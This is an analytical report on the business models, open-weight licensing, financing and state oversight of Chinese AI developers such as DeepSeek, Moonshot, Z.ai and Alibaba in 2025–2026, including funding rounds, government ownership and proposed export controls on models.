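Recruitment does depend on a company publishing its own work. DeepSeek's Liang said in 2024 that open source was "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that contributing to it earned respect. Researchers like their work to be seen and used, so a company that publishes may find it easier to hire and keep them.

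Alibaba has a further reason to release open models because it also sells cloud computing. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models raise demand for training and inference, and that companies which only make models struggle to profit from this. Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money* reports that Alibaba's Model Studio service charges customers to run GLM, MiniMax and DeepSeek models as well as Qwen. Alibaba therefore earns money from its rivals' models and has a strong reason to want them to be open. It has less reason to open its own best model, because customers can then run it on someone else's cloud.

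### Does a shortage of chips explain it?

A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that private Chinese companies released their models openly to adapt to hardware limits, leaving much of the inference to overseas clouds, and not as part of a grand strategy.

Kotasthane and colleagues reject this explanation. They argue that Chinese clouds have more inference capacity than they can use, and that older chips handle ordinary inference well enough. They also point out that Alibaba, which has the most compute, has released the most open models, while startups with less compute often tried to charge for access first. Meta released its Llama weights too, though no export control limited its chips.

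Their point about spare capacity does not fit 2026 well. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers after releasing K3, and Z.ai raised prices while it was short of compute. *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* (aiproem, 2026), a newsletter based on conversations with investors and staff at the developers, also described demand exceeding the supply of chips. Spare capacity in a data centre does not help a developer much if the chips there are too slow for a model with trillions of parameters.

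Alibaba provided a better argument against the scarcity explanation, but that argument has weakened. In April 2026 Alibaba kept its flagship Qwen3.6-Max closed on the same day that Moonshot released the weights of its best model, Kimi K2.6, according to AI Beat's *Open Weights at One Trillion*. The scarcity explanation predicts this difference, because Alibaba had plenty of compute and Moonshot did not.

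One pair of releases proves little, and Meta's example shows that companies can have other reasons to release models openly. I expect a shortage of computing power mainly to reduce the revenue a developer loses by doing so, because a developer that can't serve every customer loses less when other hosts take some of them.

### Making the hosts pay

Developers have begun to look for ways to keep the users and recover some of the money. Moonshot's licence terms have changed quickly. Under the licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, a business with more than 100 million monthly users or US$20 million in monthly revenue only had to display the name "Kimi K2" in its product, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). The K3 licence requires large hosts to negotiate a separate agreement. It applies the US$20 million threshold to revenue over a year instead of a month, and includes affiliates'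 revenue.

The GLM-5.3 Flash figures give an idea of what such payments could be worth, assuming that all hosts charge the same price and that Z.ai keeps 24.6 per cent of its API revenue as gross profit, its average for the first half of 2026. Z.ai would earn 21.6 units of gross profit on its 88 units of sales at release, but only 6.3 on its 25.7 units after 20 days. A royalty of about 17 per cent on the other hosts' 91.3 units would make up the difference. A royalty of 30 per cent, the most that Moonshot has reportedly sought from American cloud companies, would bring in 27.4 units, more than Z.ai's gross profit at release.

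This assumes that every host pays and that none raises its price or drops the model. The licence exempts small hosts, and Moonshot may have trouble enforcing it against large ones, because it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights and it is hard to trace who uses them.

Some hosts have agreed to terms anyway. The Chinese IT company Chinasoft International has disclosed a revenue-sharing arrangement with Moonshot, and the head of the American cloud company DigitalOcean has confirmed a commercial agreement, according to Exploring ChatGPT, which cites Reuters. Neither has published its percentage. A host may prefer to pay for a good relationship with the developer, including help running the model properly. Moonshot released tests with K2.6 to check whether hosts were running the model properly.

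Charging Americans also carries a political risk, as Interconnected argued while US officials were debating how to discourage the use of Chinese open models. Officials would struggle to stop people from copying a file that is already public, but they could more easily forbid American companies to sign contracts with Moonshot or pay it.

### Alibaba's more closed models

Alibaba tried keeping its flagship model closed. The newsletter aiproem reported that Lin Junyang, who had led the Qwen team, left after clashing with Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. It said Wu wanted to make more money from AI, while Lin believed in releasing models openly to build a community around them. The newsletter named no source for this, and Lin may have had other reasons to leave. If the account is right, closing models led one of the people who had made Qwen successful to leave.

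Wu still sees value in open models, and has said that a thriving community around them increases demand for cloud computing. Alibaba still releases many smaller models openly, and has since partly reopened its flagship. The licence for Qwen3.8-Max requires hosts and AI assistant businesses to negotiate a commercial agreement once they reach US$50 million in revenue, according to Forkast. Alibaba prepared these terms after Moonshot published K3, when a fully closed Qwen would have had to compete with a strong open model.

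The newsletter explained this pressure with a simple game. If only two developers have good models, both do best by keeping them closed. With three or more, one can deny the others their profits by releasing its model, because they then can't charge much for theirs. The game leaves out training costs, which the developer that stays open must keep finding money to pay.

### Business or national strategy?

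Some observers see openness as part of a contest between countries. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) described cheap Chinese models as a threat to the high prices of American developers. Kotasthane and colleagues also cite prestige as a motive, because a strong free model shows other countries that they do not have to depend on American companies.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that wide adoption of Chinese models could let China set the technical standards for AI. It describes two cycles. In the first, developers everywhere use and improve the models, which attracts more users. In the second, factories and robots that run the models produce data for training better ones. The second cycle depends on that data reaching the model developers, but a manufacturer that runs a model on its own machines to protect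 its data has no reason to give it to DeepSeek or Alibaba. Somebody would have to pay for the data or order the transfer.

There is strong evidence that Chinese models are taking usage from American ones, but only weak evidence that they are taking revenue. In the October week Chu describes, Chinese models processed more than four times as many tokens on OpenRouter as American models did, but OpenAI and Anthropic still earn about ten times as much as the Chinese developers. Cheap models also seem to have enlarged the market. Between early January and late November, the average price on OpenRouter fell by 84 per cent, but customers' total spending rose to 8.4 times its earlier level. Low prices are not evidence that a developer cares about national strategy, because a company that wants customers will undercut its rivals anyway.

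The order of events favours the business explanation. Kotasthane and colleagues found no evidence that the state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough, and they think officials embraced open models after seeing how well they were received worldwide. Yang was already reasoning commercially in March 2024, before Moonshot released its weights, when he said that a company with a leading model would probably be irrational to give it away, and that laggards might do so to cause disruption.

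Developers have since behaved much as he predicted. Moonshot introduced its paid licence with K3, its strongest model yet. Alibaba closed its flagship while the state was still encouraging openness, which is hard to explain if national strategy determines what companies release. Officials could be content with open releases of the smaller Qwen models, but then their strategy explains little about the decisions that cost the most money.

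The developers' leaders also told a contributor to Asia Society's report, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, that the government had not pressed them to close their weights, and they called Alibaba's choice a business decision. But they had little reason to tell a visitor from an American institute about official pressure. The press also reported that month that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's strongest models.

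Z.ai's later decision to hold back the weights of GLM-5.4 is harder to explain. Willison reported that the company promised to release them after "necessary safety hardening". Safety is a plausible reason, because the model's predecessor, GLM-5.3, had the highest score of any open-weight model on a measure of hacking ability in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. But the delay also made Z.ai the only seller for a time, weeks or months after other hosts had taken most of the business in GLM-5.3 Flash. Official pressure to keep the model from foreigners seems less likely, because Willison, who lives in California, could use it with a paid subscription. If Z.ai publishes the weights only once a newer model is on sale, that would suggest money was the main reason.

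DeepSeek is the least likely to close its models. It told Asia Society's contributor that it intends to keep releasing its weights, and it depends less on sales than Z.ai does because it has investors' money. As long as DeepSeek keeps releasing its weights, its rivals can charge for a closed model only if customers find it clearly better than DeepSeek's free one.

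## Who pays for the losses?

Shareholders cover most of the startups' losses. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent pay for AI out of their other businesses and, increasingly, with bank loans. The state invests in developers too, but it supplies a larger share of the funding for chips and servers.

The losses are smaller than the sums the developers need. DeepSeek lost more than 700 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026 and spent 11 billion yuan on AI infrastructure, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*. The loss may have been in dollars, since reports of DeepSeek's revenue seem to have confused the two currencies, but even then DeepSeek would have spent more than twice as much on infrastructure as it lost. A developer can run out of cash long before its losses look alarming, because it pays for a chip at once but its accounts spread the cost over the years it uses the chip.

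### Capital spending

Rhodium Group's September 2026 report *Examining China's AI Financing* looks at how 13 companies pay for AI. They are Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, the three big state-owned telecoms companies, Z.ai, MiniMax and four independent data-centre operators. Based on companies' spending plans, Rhodium expects capital spending on AI infrastructure to reach 932 billion yuan (US$139 billion) in 2026, 103 per cent more than in 2025, and to grow another 39 per cent in 2027. The total includes the plans of ByteDance, which is not one of the 13 but adds more to growth in 2026 than any other company.

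The total includes spending by Huawei and the telecoms companies, so much of the money is not the frontier developers' own. Even so, the total is only about 17 per cent of the roughly US$800 billion that Rhodium expects data centres in the United States to cost this year. The rating agency Moody's similarly expects the six largest American cloud companies to spend over US$785 billion, about six times as much as their Chinese peers, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail U.S. Peers* (2026).

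Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu used to cover their spending comfortably. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left from running the business after capital spending, was 170 billion yuan in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was minus 16 billion, about 100 billion yuan lower than half the 2025 total. Capital spending was one cause. Another was that Tencent paid about 51 billion yuan in advance for AI-related purchases in the second quarter, nearly as much as its capital spending that quarter.

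The businesses that bring in the cash are also under strain. Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026), a summary of Rhodium's report, notes that 57 per cent of the big cloud companies' revenue in 2025 depended on Chinese consumers. Alibaba's e-commerce profit fell 44 per cent in its latest financial year, mainly because of a price war with JD.com and Meituan. Its AI apps lost 14 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of 3 billion. Alibaba's e-commerce business can cover losses of that size for a while, but the price war makes this harder.

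DeepSeek relied entirely on the hedge fund High-Flyer for funding until this year, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). High-Flyer makes its money trading Chinese shares, so DeepSeek's funding depended on the stock market long before it had outside investors.

### Loans and leases

American cloud companies have covered a similar shortage of cash by selling bonds, while Chinese companies mostly borrow from banks. In September 2026, ByteDance reportedly borrowed US$29.6 billion offshore from about 30 banks.

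Borrowing in yuan is cheap. Tencent paid a median rate of 2.8 per cent on its long-term yuan loans in 2025, compared with an average of about 4.4 per cent on the long-term bonds of the five largest American cloud companies. But Tencent and Baidu paid only about 2.6 per cent on their long-term yuan bonds, so cost does not explain why Chinese companies prefer loans. According to Huxiu, two of Rhodium's reasons are that banks ask for less disclosure than bond investors do and like data centres as collateral.

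Companies can also lease chips. In a sale and leaseback, a company sells its chips to a leasing firm for cash and then pays rent to keep using them. In the first half of 2026, 54.3 per cent of China's new computing-centre projects used some form of finance leasing. The leasing firm takes a risk because nobody knows what a used chip will be worth in three years. After a Sichuan company that had financed chips this way went bankrupt, 15 leasing firms lost money.

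### Shares in the startups

A startup has little steady cash flow and few assets to pledge to a bank, so it sells shares. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan this way in 2025 and 179 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Rhodium figures reported by Bianews. DeepSeek's second round, which closed in October, probably takes the total above 280 billion.

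At first the buyers of the startups' shares are venture capital funds and other companies, which hope to sell at a higher price later. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of Chinese ownership records, covers five independent developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Tencent has invested in all five. Alibaba has invested in three of them and owns 12.6 per cent of MiniMax. Some of the startups' losses therefore fall on the shareholders of their largest competitors.

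A stock listing lets these early investors sell their shares and gives the company a way to raise more money. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax a day later. In July MiniMax raised another HK$16 billion, about US$2 billion, by selling new shares and bonds that convert into shares. That would cover about three and a half years of adjusted losses at the rate of the first half of 2026.

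Investors are valuing Chinese developers at high multiples of their revenue. Rhodium found that Z.ai's valuation was about 46 times its annualised revenue, Moonshot's 50 times and DeepSeek's 163 times, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 times for Anthropic. DeepSeek's multiple has probably fallen since, to about 92, based on its latest valuation of US$91.7 billion and Epoch AI's revenue estimate of US$1 billion.

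A high multiple makes it easier to raise money. A company valued at 50 times its revenue can raise a year's revenue by selling 2 per cent of its shares. At 21 times, it would have to sell almost 5 per cent. But the multiple can fall faster than a developer can cut its spending. Z.ai's and MiniMax's shares dropped sharply in the summer of 2026, partly because pre-listing investors became free to sell. Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's report, told CNBC that China's frontier labs would depend heavily on a good stock market.

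Moonshot plans to join them in Hong Kong, while DeepSeek is reportedly preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. Many Chinese startups put a holding company in the Cayman Islands above their Chinese business, which makes it easier to take foreign money and list abroad. WireScreen reports that regulators are now pressing companies to give up this arrangement. StepFun did so in April 2026, and Moonshot was reportedly considering it.

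### Government funds and subsidies

State funds and related institutions supplied about 25 per cent of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, according to Bianews. Rhodium estimates that government funds and investment platforms have supplied 47 per cent of the funding for chips and servers since 2023. Banks, most of them state-owned, supplied a further 14 per cent. Private investors provided most of the money for models and apps.

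The difference suits lenders because a server can secure a loan, whereas much of a developer's value lies in its researchers, who can leave. Officials also have reason to favor chips, since US controls hurt most there. Rhodium expected state-led investment to stay focused on chips even if it became more aggressive.

Much of the state's money passes through guidance funds, which CSET's *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* describes as public-private funds that invest in strategic and emerging technologies. The wider group of government venture funds gets most of its money from taxes, land sales, state-owned companies and banks, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. At the national level, the government launched a 60 billion yuan AI investment fund in 2025. According to Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private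 capital investment*, it was also reportedly considering spending about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a network of AI data centres. That would be far more than the state has put into model developers.

Funds that look private may be investing state money as well. Government-led funds supplied 41 per cent of the capital in Chinese private equity and venture capital funds in 2023, and together with state-owned companies they supplied 78 per cent, according to Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away*. A startup that refused all state money would have had to turn down much of the country's venture capital.

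Local governments also give money without taking shares. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) describes subsidies, tax breaks and grants that encourage companies to follow national priorities. Some cities issue computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting compute. A voucher covering 30 per cent of a 10 million yuan bill would save the company 3 million yuan.

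### DeepSeek's two rounds

DeepSeek started taking outside money to pay for better models and to offer shares to employees who might otherwise leave for newly listed competitors, according to a venture capital investor cited in Caixin's *China's Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever*. Several market participants told Caixin that the first round was closed to foreign investors.

The table shows what the main investors put in. Most of the figures come from The Information, as relayed in the Chinese press.

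| Billion yuan | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | about 50 | 105.5 |
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | none reported |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL and its chairman | 5 | 10 |
| Monolith, a venture capital firm | 3 | 7.5 |
| National AI fund | 1 | 1 |
| State-backed share of the round | about 2% | about 27% |

The national AI fund's 1 billion yuan was 2 per cent of the first round, so it probably accounts for all or nearly all of the state's share. The second round brought in nearly 30 investors. China Mobile and the state-backed broker Citic Securities each contributed roughly 8 billion yuan. China Telecom, the investment bank CICC, the insurer China Life and the chipmakers SMIC and CXMT also took part. Companies such as Meituan, Geely, Midea and the phone maker Vivo put in 1 to 3 billion yuan each.

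DeepSeek doubled the size of the second round partway through. According to The Information, it did so partly because the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan during the four months of fundraising, and partly to build up cash in case the AI boom ended. Building up cash was probably the bigger reason. DeepSeek had first sought 50 billion yuan and would have needed about 63 billion to buy the same number of servers at the new price, but it raised 105.5 billion.

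Liang arranged DeepSeek's first funding round to keep control of the company. Every investor except the national AI fund had to invest through an entity held by Liang, give up its votes and promise not to sell for five years unless the company listed sooner. TMTPost reported that before the round Liang had raised his direct holding from 1 to 34 per cent and controlled all the votes. He presumably held the rest through other entities. WireScreen's records for 6 August attribute 81.6 per cent of DeepSeek to him and 0.28 per cent to the fund, the only outside investor with a vote.

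The planned Shanghai listing could undo some of this. It would let the first-round investors sell before the five years were up, and Liang would also have to deal with public shareholders.

### Why 27 per cent of a round is about 5 per cent of the company

The second round's investors hold their 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek through a partnership, according to the registration records reported by Yicai Global. State-backed investors supplied 27 per cent of the money, so they own 27 per cent of that 17.3 per cent:

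0.27 × 17.3% = 4.7%

The result is almost the same when calculated from the valuation. State-backed investors put in about 28.5 billion yuan, which is 4.6 per cent of the company's 615.5 billion yuan value.

The national AI fund also has its stake from June, which the new shares would have diluted from 0.28 to about 0.23 per cent. Including this stake, the state-backed total would be roughly 4.9 per cent. Liang would still have about 67 per cent if he neither bought nor sold shares in the second round. It is not publicly known whether the new investors have votes, but he could outvote them even if they all did and voted together.

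The state has still become a much more important investor in DeepSeek. In October, only weeks after Rhodium predicted that state investment would stay focused on chips, the state supplied about 28 times as much money as in June. 27 per cent looks high for a model developer, although it is close to the average for the whole AI industry.

### Does state money bring state direction?

It helps to separate four things that often get lumped together as state support.

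| | What the developer gets | What the state gets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | Capital | A share of the company's value | The social security fund's indirect holding in Moonshot |
| Vote | Nothing extra | A say in decisions that go to shareholders | The national AI fund's shares in DeepSeek |
| Subsidy | Cash or lower costs | Progress towards a policy goal, often under conditions | A city's computing vouchers |
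| Contract | Revenue | The service it paid for | Z.ai's transport models for Hangzhou |

A stake gives the state little direct power if someone else casts the votes. For example, none of the 13 direct shareholders of Moonshot's Beijing company is a government body. WireScreen traced their ownership through funds and partnerships to the ultimate owners, and attributed 18.1 per cent of the company to 18 government bodies. If a city owned half of a fund that held 10 per cent of Moonshot, this method would attribute 5 per cent to the city, but the fund's managers would normally decide how to use its votes. The largest of the 18 is the national social security fund, with 7.4 per cent, and the others include the city government of Yangzhou. Getting them all to agree on what Moonshot should build would be hard.

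If state money brought state direction, the developers with the most of it should follow the state's aims most closely. The table gives WireScreen's figures, which predate DeepSeek's second funding round.

| | Held by the founder or founders | Held by government bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 51.8% | 18.1% |
| Z.ai | 30.2%, by eight shareholders acting together | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
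| DeepSeek | 81.6% | 0.28% |
| MiniMax | 22.7%, with extra votes that give control | No figure |

Ownership figures for three developers suggest that the size of the state's stake is a poor guide to what a developer does. Moonshot has the largest state holding of the three, but it has earned more than half its revenue abroad since late 2025 and wants American cloud companies to sell its model. Z.ai has a much smaller state holding but did far more work for government bodies, then let that business shrink. Three companies are too few to settle the matter, and the figures for Moonshot and DeepSeek cover only their Chinese operating companies.

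The timing of state investment also weakens the inference. None of the five companies in WireScreen's study began as state-owned, and state investors arrived after the companies had produced results. China Mobile may have bought into DeepSeek because officials wanted it to, or because it expected the shares to go up.

But small stakes can come with special rights. Cheng and Lim found that the state usually holds a minority of an AI company's shares and influences strategy through board seats and preferred shares, leaving daily business to the managers. Their cases include Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek but not DeepSeek or Moonshot, and they acknowledge that public documents don't show every channel of influence. The national AI fund's 0.28 per cent vote in DeepSeek could carry more influence if it came with a right to block decisions or see confidential plans, but nobody has reported such a right.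 Officials also have legal powers over companies in which the state owns no shares.

The state has more obvious influence over the industry as a whole. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* argues that how the government allocates funding, and on what terms, now disproportionately determines what companies build. The 47 per cent share in chips and servers supports this. The state can change which chips developers can buy by paying for chip factories, without giving the developers orders.

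### Why some developers might refuse

State investors often want more than a return. In KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*, Liang Sumin of Inno Investment Bank says their money usually comes with targets for jobs, taxes, local output and fixed assets. Many decisions also need approval at a meeting of senior officials. These conditions suit a battery factory better than a model developer that employs a few hundred researchers and sells to customers in California.

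A developer with foreign customers also worries that a government shareholder will make them less willing to trust it with their data. Such a shareholder could attract the attention of US officials, who already restrict some Chinese companies over their links to the state or the military.

These are good reasons for caution, but no frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it turned state investors away because of them. Despite its foreign sales, Moonshot accepted money from China Mobile and from state-backed funds in Beijing and Shanghai, China Daily reported. Refusing state money might not have helped much, since in June 2026 the US Defense Department added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, though neither is state-owned.

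Moonshot's foreign customers may soon learn how much of the company government bodies own. Moonshot will have to publish a prospectus, and the one Z.ai published for its Hong Kong listing disclosed the share that government bodies held in Z.ai.

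## What does the Chinese state want from the developers, and what can it make them do?

Government bodies own only small stakes in the leading startups, but Chinese officials have considerable power even over companies in which the state owns nothing. They can keep a company's chatbot off the market, undo its sale to a foreign buyer, or stop its researchers from leaving the country. How officials use these powers is better evidence of the developers' independence than who owns their shares.

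### Four aims

In its New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017, the government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also wanted AI to be used in manufacturing, health care, transport, public administration and, as Luong notes, the armed forces.

Since then officials have mostly emphasised getting AI used. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the "AI Plus" programme, which aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Small free models are good enough for many of these uses, so the programme doesn't depend on China having the world's best model. Luong reports that the government also subsidises API access and buys model licences outright. Robots are another priority. Chan told Congress that they feature prominently in the latest five-year plan and are a key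 target for a new US$138 billion national venture fund.

The state's second aim is to rely less on foreign technology. In 2018, after the United States sanctioned the telecoms company ZTE, Xi Jinping told leading scientists that core technologies such as chips could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for". The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, includes "extraordinary measures" to overcome US export controls, particularly in semiconductors. This aim can conflict with wide adoption of AI, since a factory manager who wants AI quickly may prefer foreign chips.

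Officials also want political control over what AI tells people. Alvin Wang Graylin, a contributor to Asia Society's report on the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Another contributor, Paul Triolo, thought this was beginning to change and that Chinese institutions were taking cyberattacks and loss of control over AI more seriously.

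The fourth aim is military strength. According to Chan, the army and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. Under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", civilian companies and universities contribute to defence, and the army's research is put to civilian use. The policy makes it harder to tell whether a company doing ordinary research is also helping the army.

Xi opened the Shanghai conference with a speech that put openness at the centre of China's AI policy. He promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, and 29 countries signed up to a new AI cooperation organisation based in the city. Kristy Loke, who analysed the speech for Asia Society, argued that Xi wanted Chinese companies to go beyond free model weights and share the know-how and infrastructure that other countries need to build their own AI. But at the time,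 his commerce ministry was discussing how to keep some of China's best models in the country.

### Control of content

Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public in China have had to follow interim rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other agencies. The rules forbid, among other things, content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and an entry in an official register.

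A technical standard from February 2024 added numerical thresholds to the assessment. The developer keeps a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including questions about Chinese politics and history. In a test, the model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of the permitted ones. Without the limit on refusals, a developer could pass with a model that never discussed politics.

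Officials also do some of the testing. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were putting batches of questions to models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others. Every developer that runs a public chatbot in China has accepted this regime, the clearest case of the state shaping the models themselves.

The rules do not apply to a model that a company uses internally or offers only abroad. But a model trained to comply with them can behave the same way when it is used abroad. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. A foreign company can train some of this away, as the American search company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1, publishing the result in February 2025. Chinese regulators can't easily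 stop that, because the weights are already on other people's machines.

Complying with content rules takes developers time and money, and those who spoke to Graylin found the existing rules burdensome. But the rules have not prevented rapid progress. Loke points out that the State Council told regulators to issue narrow prohibitions and avoid discouraging well-meaning innovation, and that strong models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot appeared under this system.

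### Shares, Party branches and company data

Some state shareholdings give the state more influence than their size suggests. Companies linked to the internet regulator have bought 1 per cent stakes, often called golden shares, in subsidiaries of internet groups. In April 2021 one of these companies bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Another took a similar stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary in January 2023.

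Both subsidiaries distribute news, videos or other media, so these stakes more likely reflect the state's concern with content than an attempt to direct AI research. A director can raise objections before a product launches, whereas a regulator usually acts afterwards. One director in three can't outvote the other two, but they would hesitate to ignore the regulator's representative.

The Communist Party also has branches inside private companies. Its constitution requires any workplace with three or more Party members to form one, and company law requires the firm to provide the conditions for its activities. The branches' roles range from organising study sessions to advising senior managers. ByteDance has had a Party committee since 2017. In April 2018, regulators closed its popular joke app, Neihan Duanzi. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly, promised to strengthen Party work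 in the company, and said that ByteDance would expand its content-checking staff from 6,000 to 10,000. Officials got ByteDance to commit to changes in its hiring and management within days by closing a product, but it is much harder to tell what the committee achieved by itself.

Chinese law gives the state broad access to data. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Officials could therefore demand records of foreigners' conversations with DeepSeek's chatbot, which the company stores in China. Such demands are secret, so it is not publicly known how often officials make them, if at all. China's foreign ministry said in February 2025 that the government would never require companies to collect or store data illegally. That assurance does not rule out demands under the intelligence law, which would be legal in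 China.

The authorities have used other data laws openly. Two days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York in 2021, the internet regulator announced a cybersecurity review, and it soon ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Didi left the New York exchange the following year and paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan. No frontier developer has suffered anything comparable, but Didi's experience gives them good reason to consult regulators before listing abroad. Graylin found that Beijing was reluctant to see leading companies list internationally, which leaves Shanghai and Hong Kong as the main places for AI startups to sell shares.

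### Travel, foreign buyers and public contracts

Travel restrictions directly affect the people who know how to build the models. The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. It is unclear from the report alone whether this was a response to official pressure or the employer's own precaution against losing staff. By July 2026 the government itself had extended travel curbs to leading AI staff at private companies, according to The Straits Times. The newspaper also published *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

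The same newspaper reported that Manus, an AI startup founded by Chinese entrepreneurs, had moved abroad and sold itself to Meta for US$2 billion. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. Officials also investigated whether other startups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws, and in June they tightened the rules on overseas deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data.

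Moving its headquarters was evidently not enough to put Manus beyond Beijing's reach. Although the buyer, Meta, was American, the government could still apply pressure because Manus's founders and technology had come from China. The founders may not lose much money, because Graylin said he had heard a report that Tencent was buying Manus for more than Meta had offered.

Buying from developers is a gentler way for the state to influence them. A developer that wants government contracts may adapt its products to the government's needs. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "AI employees", software based on DeepSeek's models, to help with official documents and other work. But an office that runs DeepSeek's free weights on its own servers may pay the company nothing, which gives officials little influence over it. They have more influence over a developer that depends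 on public projects, as Z.ai once did, though Z.ai has since found faster growth elsewhere.

### Limits on foreign access to models

China keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025). Exporters may not send prohibited technologies abroad at all, but they can seek permission to export restricted ones under procedures set out in other laws.

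Beijing has used the catalogue in an AI dispute before. In August 2020 President Trump ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance, which would have forced it to sell TikTok's American business. Three weeks later the commerce ministry added AI technologies for interacting with users and for recommending content to the catalogue's restricted list, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. TikTok uses recommendation software to choose videos, so ByteDance then needed permission to sell that software to an American buyer. Beijing could therefore block or shape a deal that Washington was trying to force.

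In July 2026 three people told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that officials were considering limits on foreigners' access to China's most advanced models. The commerce ministry had led meetings over the previous month with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The meetings covered closed and more open models, including unreleased ones. One source said that officials had also talked about restricting who could fund AI startups, and about making it an offence under the national security law to leak or steal AI technology.

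Other proposals, described in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, would stop foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance, and would increase scrutiny of foreign takeovers. Officials were asking the industry for its views. A ban on production at TSMC would hurt Alibaba and ByteDance if they could not get the same chips made in China.

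The timing had much to do with American models. Chinese officials were worried that the United States might use Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, against China. In June the US government had ordered Anthropic to block foreigners' access to Mythos and Fable, although it later lifted the restriction on Fable. Chinese officials could conclude from this that China needed powerful models of its own and that such models might be too important to share.

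A draft that followed on 16 October would add 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them concerning AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The table combines that article with AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) and Chan Ho-him's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026).

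| Proposed treatment | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data; agents for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work |
| Restricted | Models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities; some AI chip designs |
| Simpler licensing | Exports of open-source technology; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad |
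| Outside the controls | Access through APIs, websites and apps; technology already public through open release or academic papers |

The draft is much narrower than a ban on foreign use. It resembles an idea Chinese legal experts had discussed in May, under which basic open models would require a simple filing, more advanced ones would require a security review, and the most sensitive would be barred from public release or foreign use.

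Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are both above the proposed threshold. K3's weights are already public, so the technology they contain should fall outside the controls. A successor of the same size would not be public until its release, so Moonshot would presumably need a licence before publishing the weights, even if the procedure was simple. A smaller model could avoid the parameter limit but might still meet the test for world-leading capabilities.

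The exemption for APIs could change which business models are profitable. If the American cloud companies that Moonshot is courting ran a restricted model on their own machines, that would count as overseas deployment and require a licence. Moonshot could sell the same model through its own API without a licence, but it would have to find the chips to run it. The rule is meant to protect Chinese technology, but it could make the shortage of compute more expensive for Moonshot. Alibaba has more chips and its own cloud, so it would find it easier to sell access directly.

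The draft also makes official pressure a more likely reason for Z.ai to hold back the weights of GLM-5.4 while selling access to it. It makes the same distinction between weights and paid access, so officials could have wanted Z.ai to keep the weights in China while welcoming foreign subscribers. Nobody has reported that they asked for this, and Z.ai's own explanation, safety work, is still plausible.

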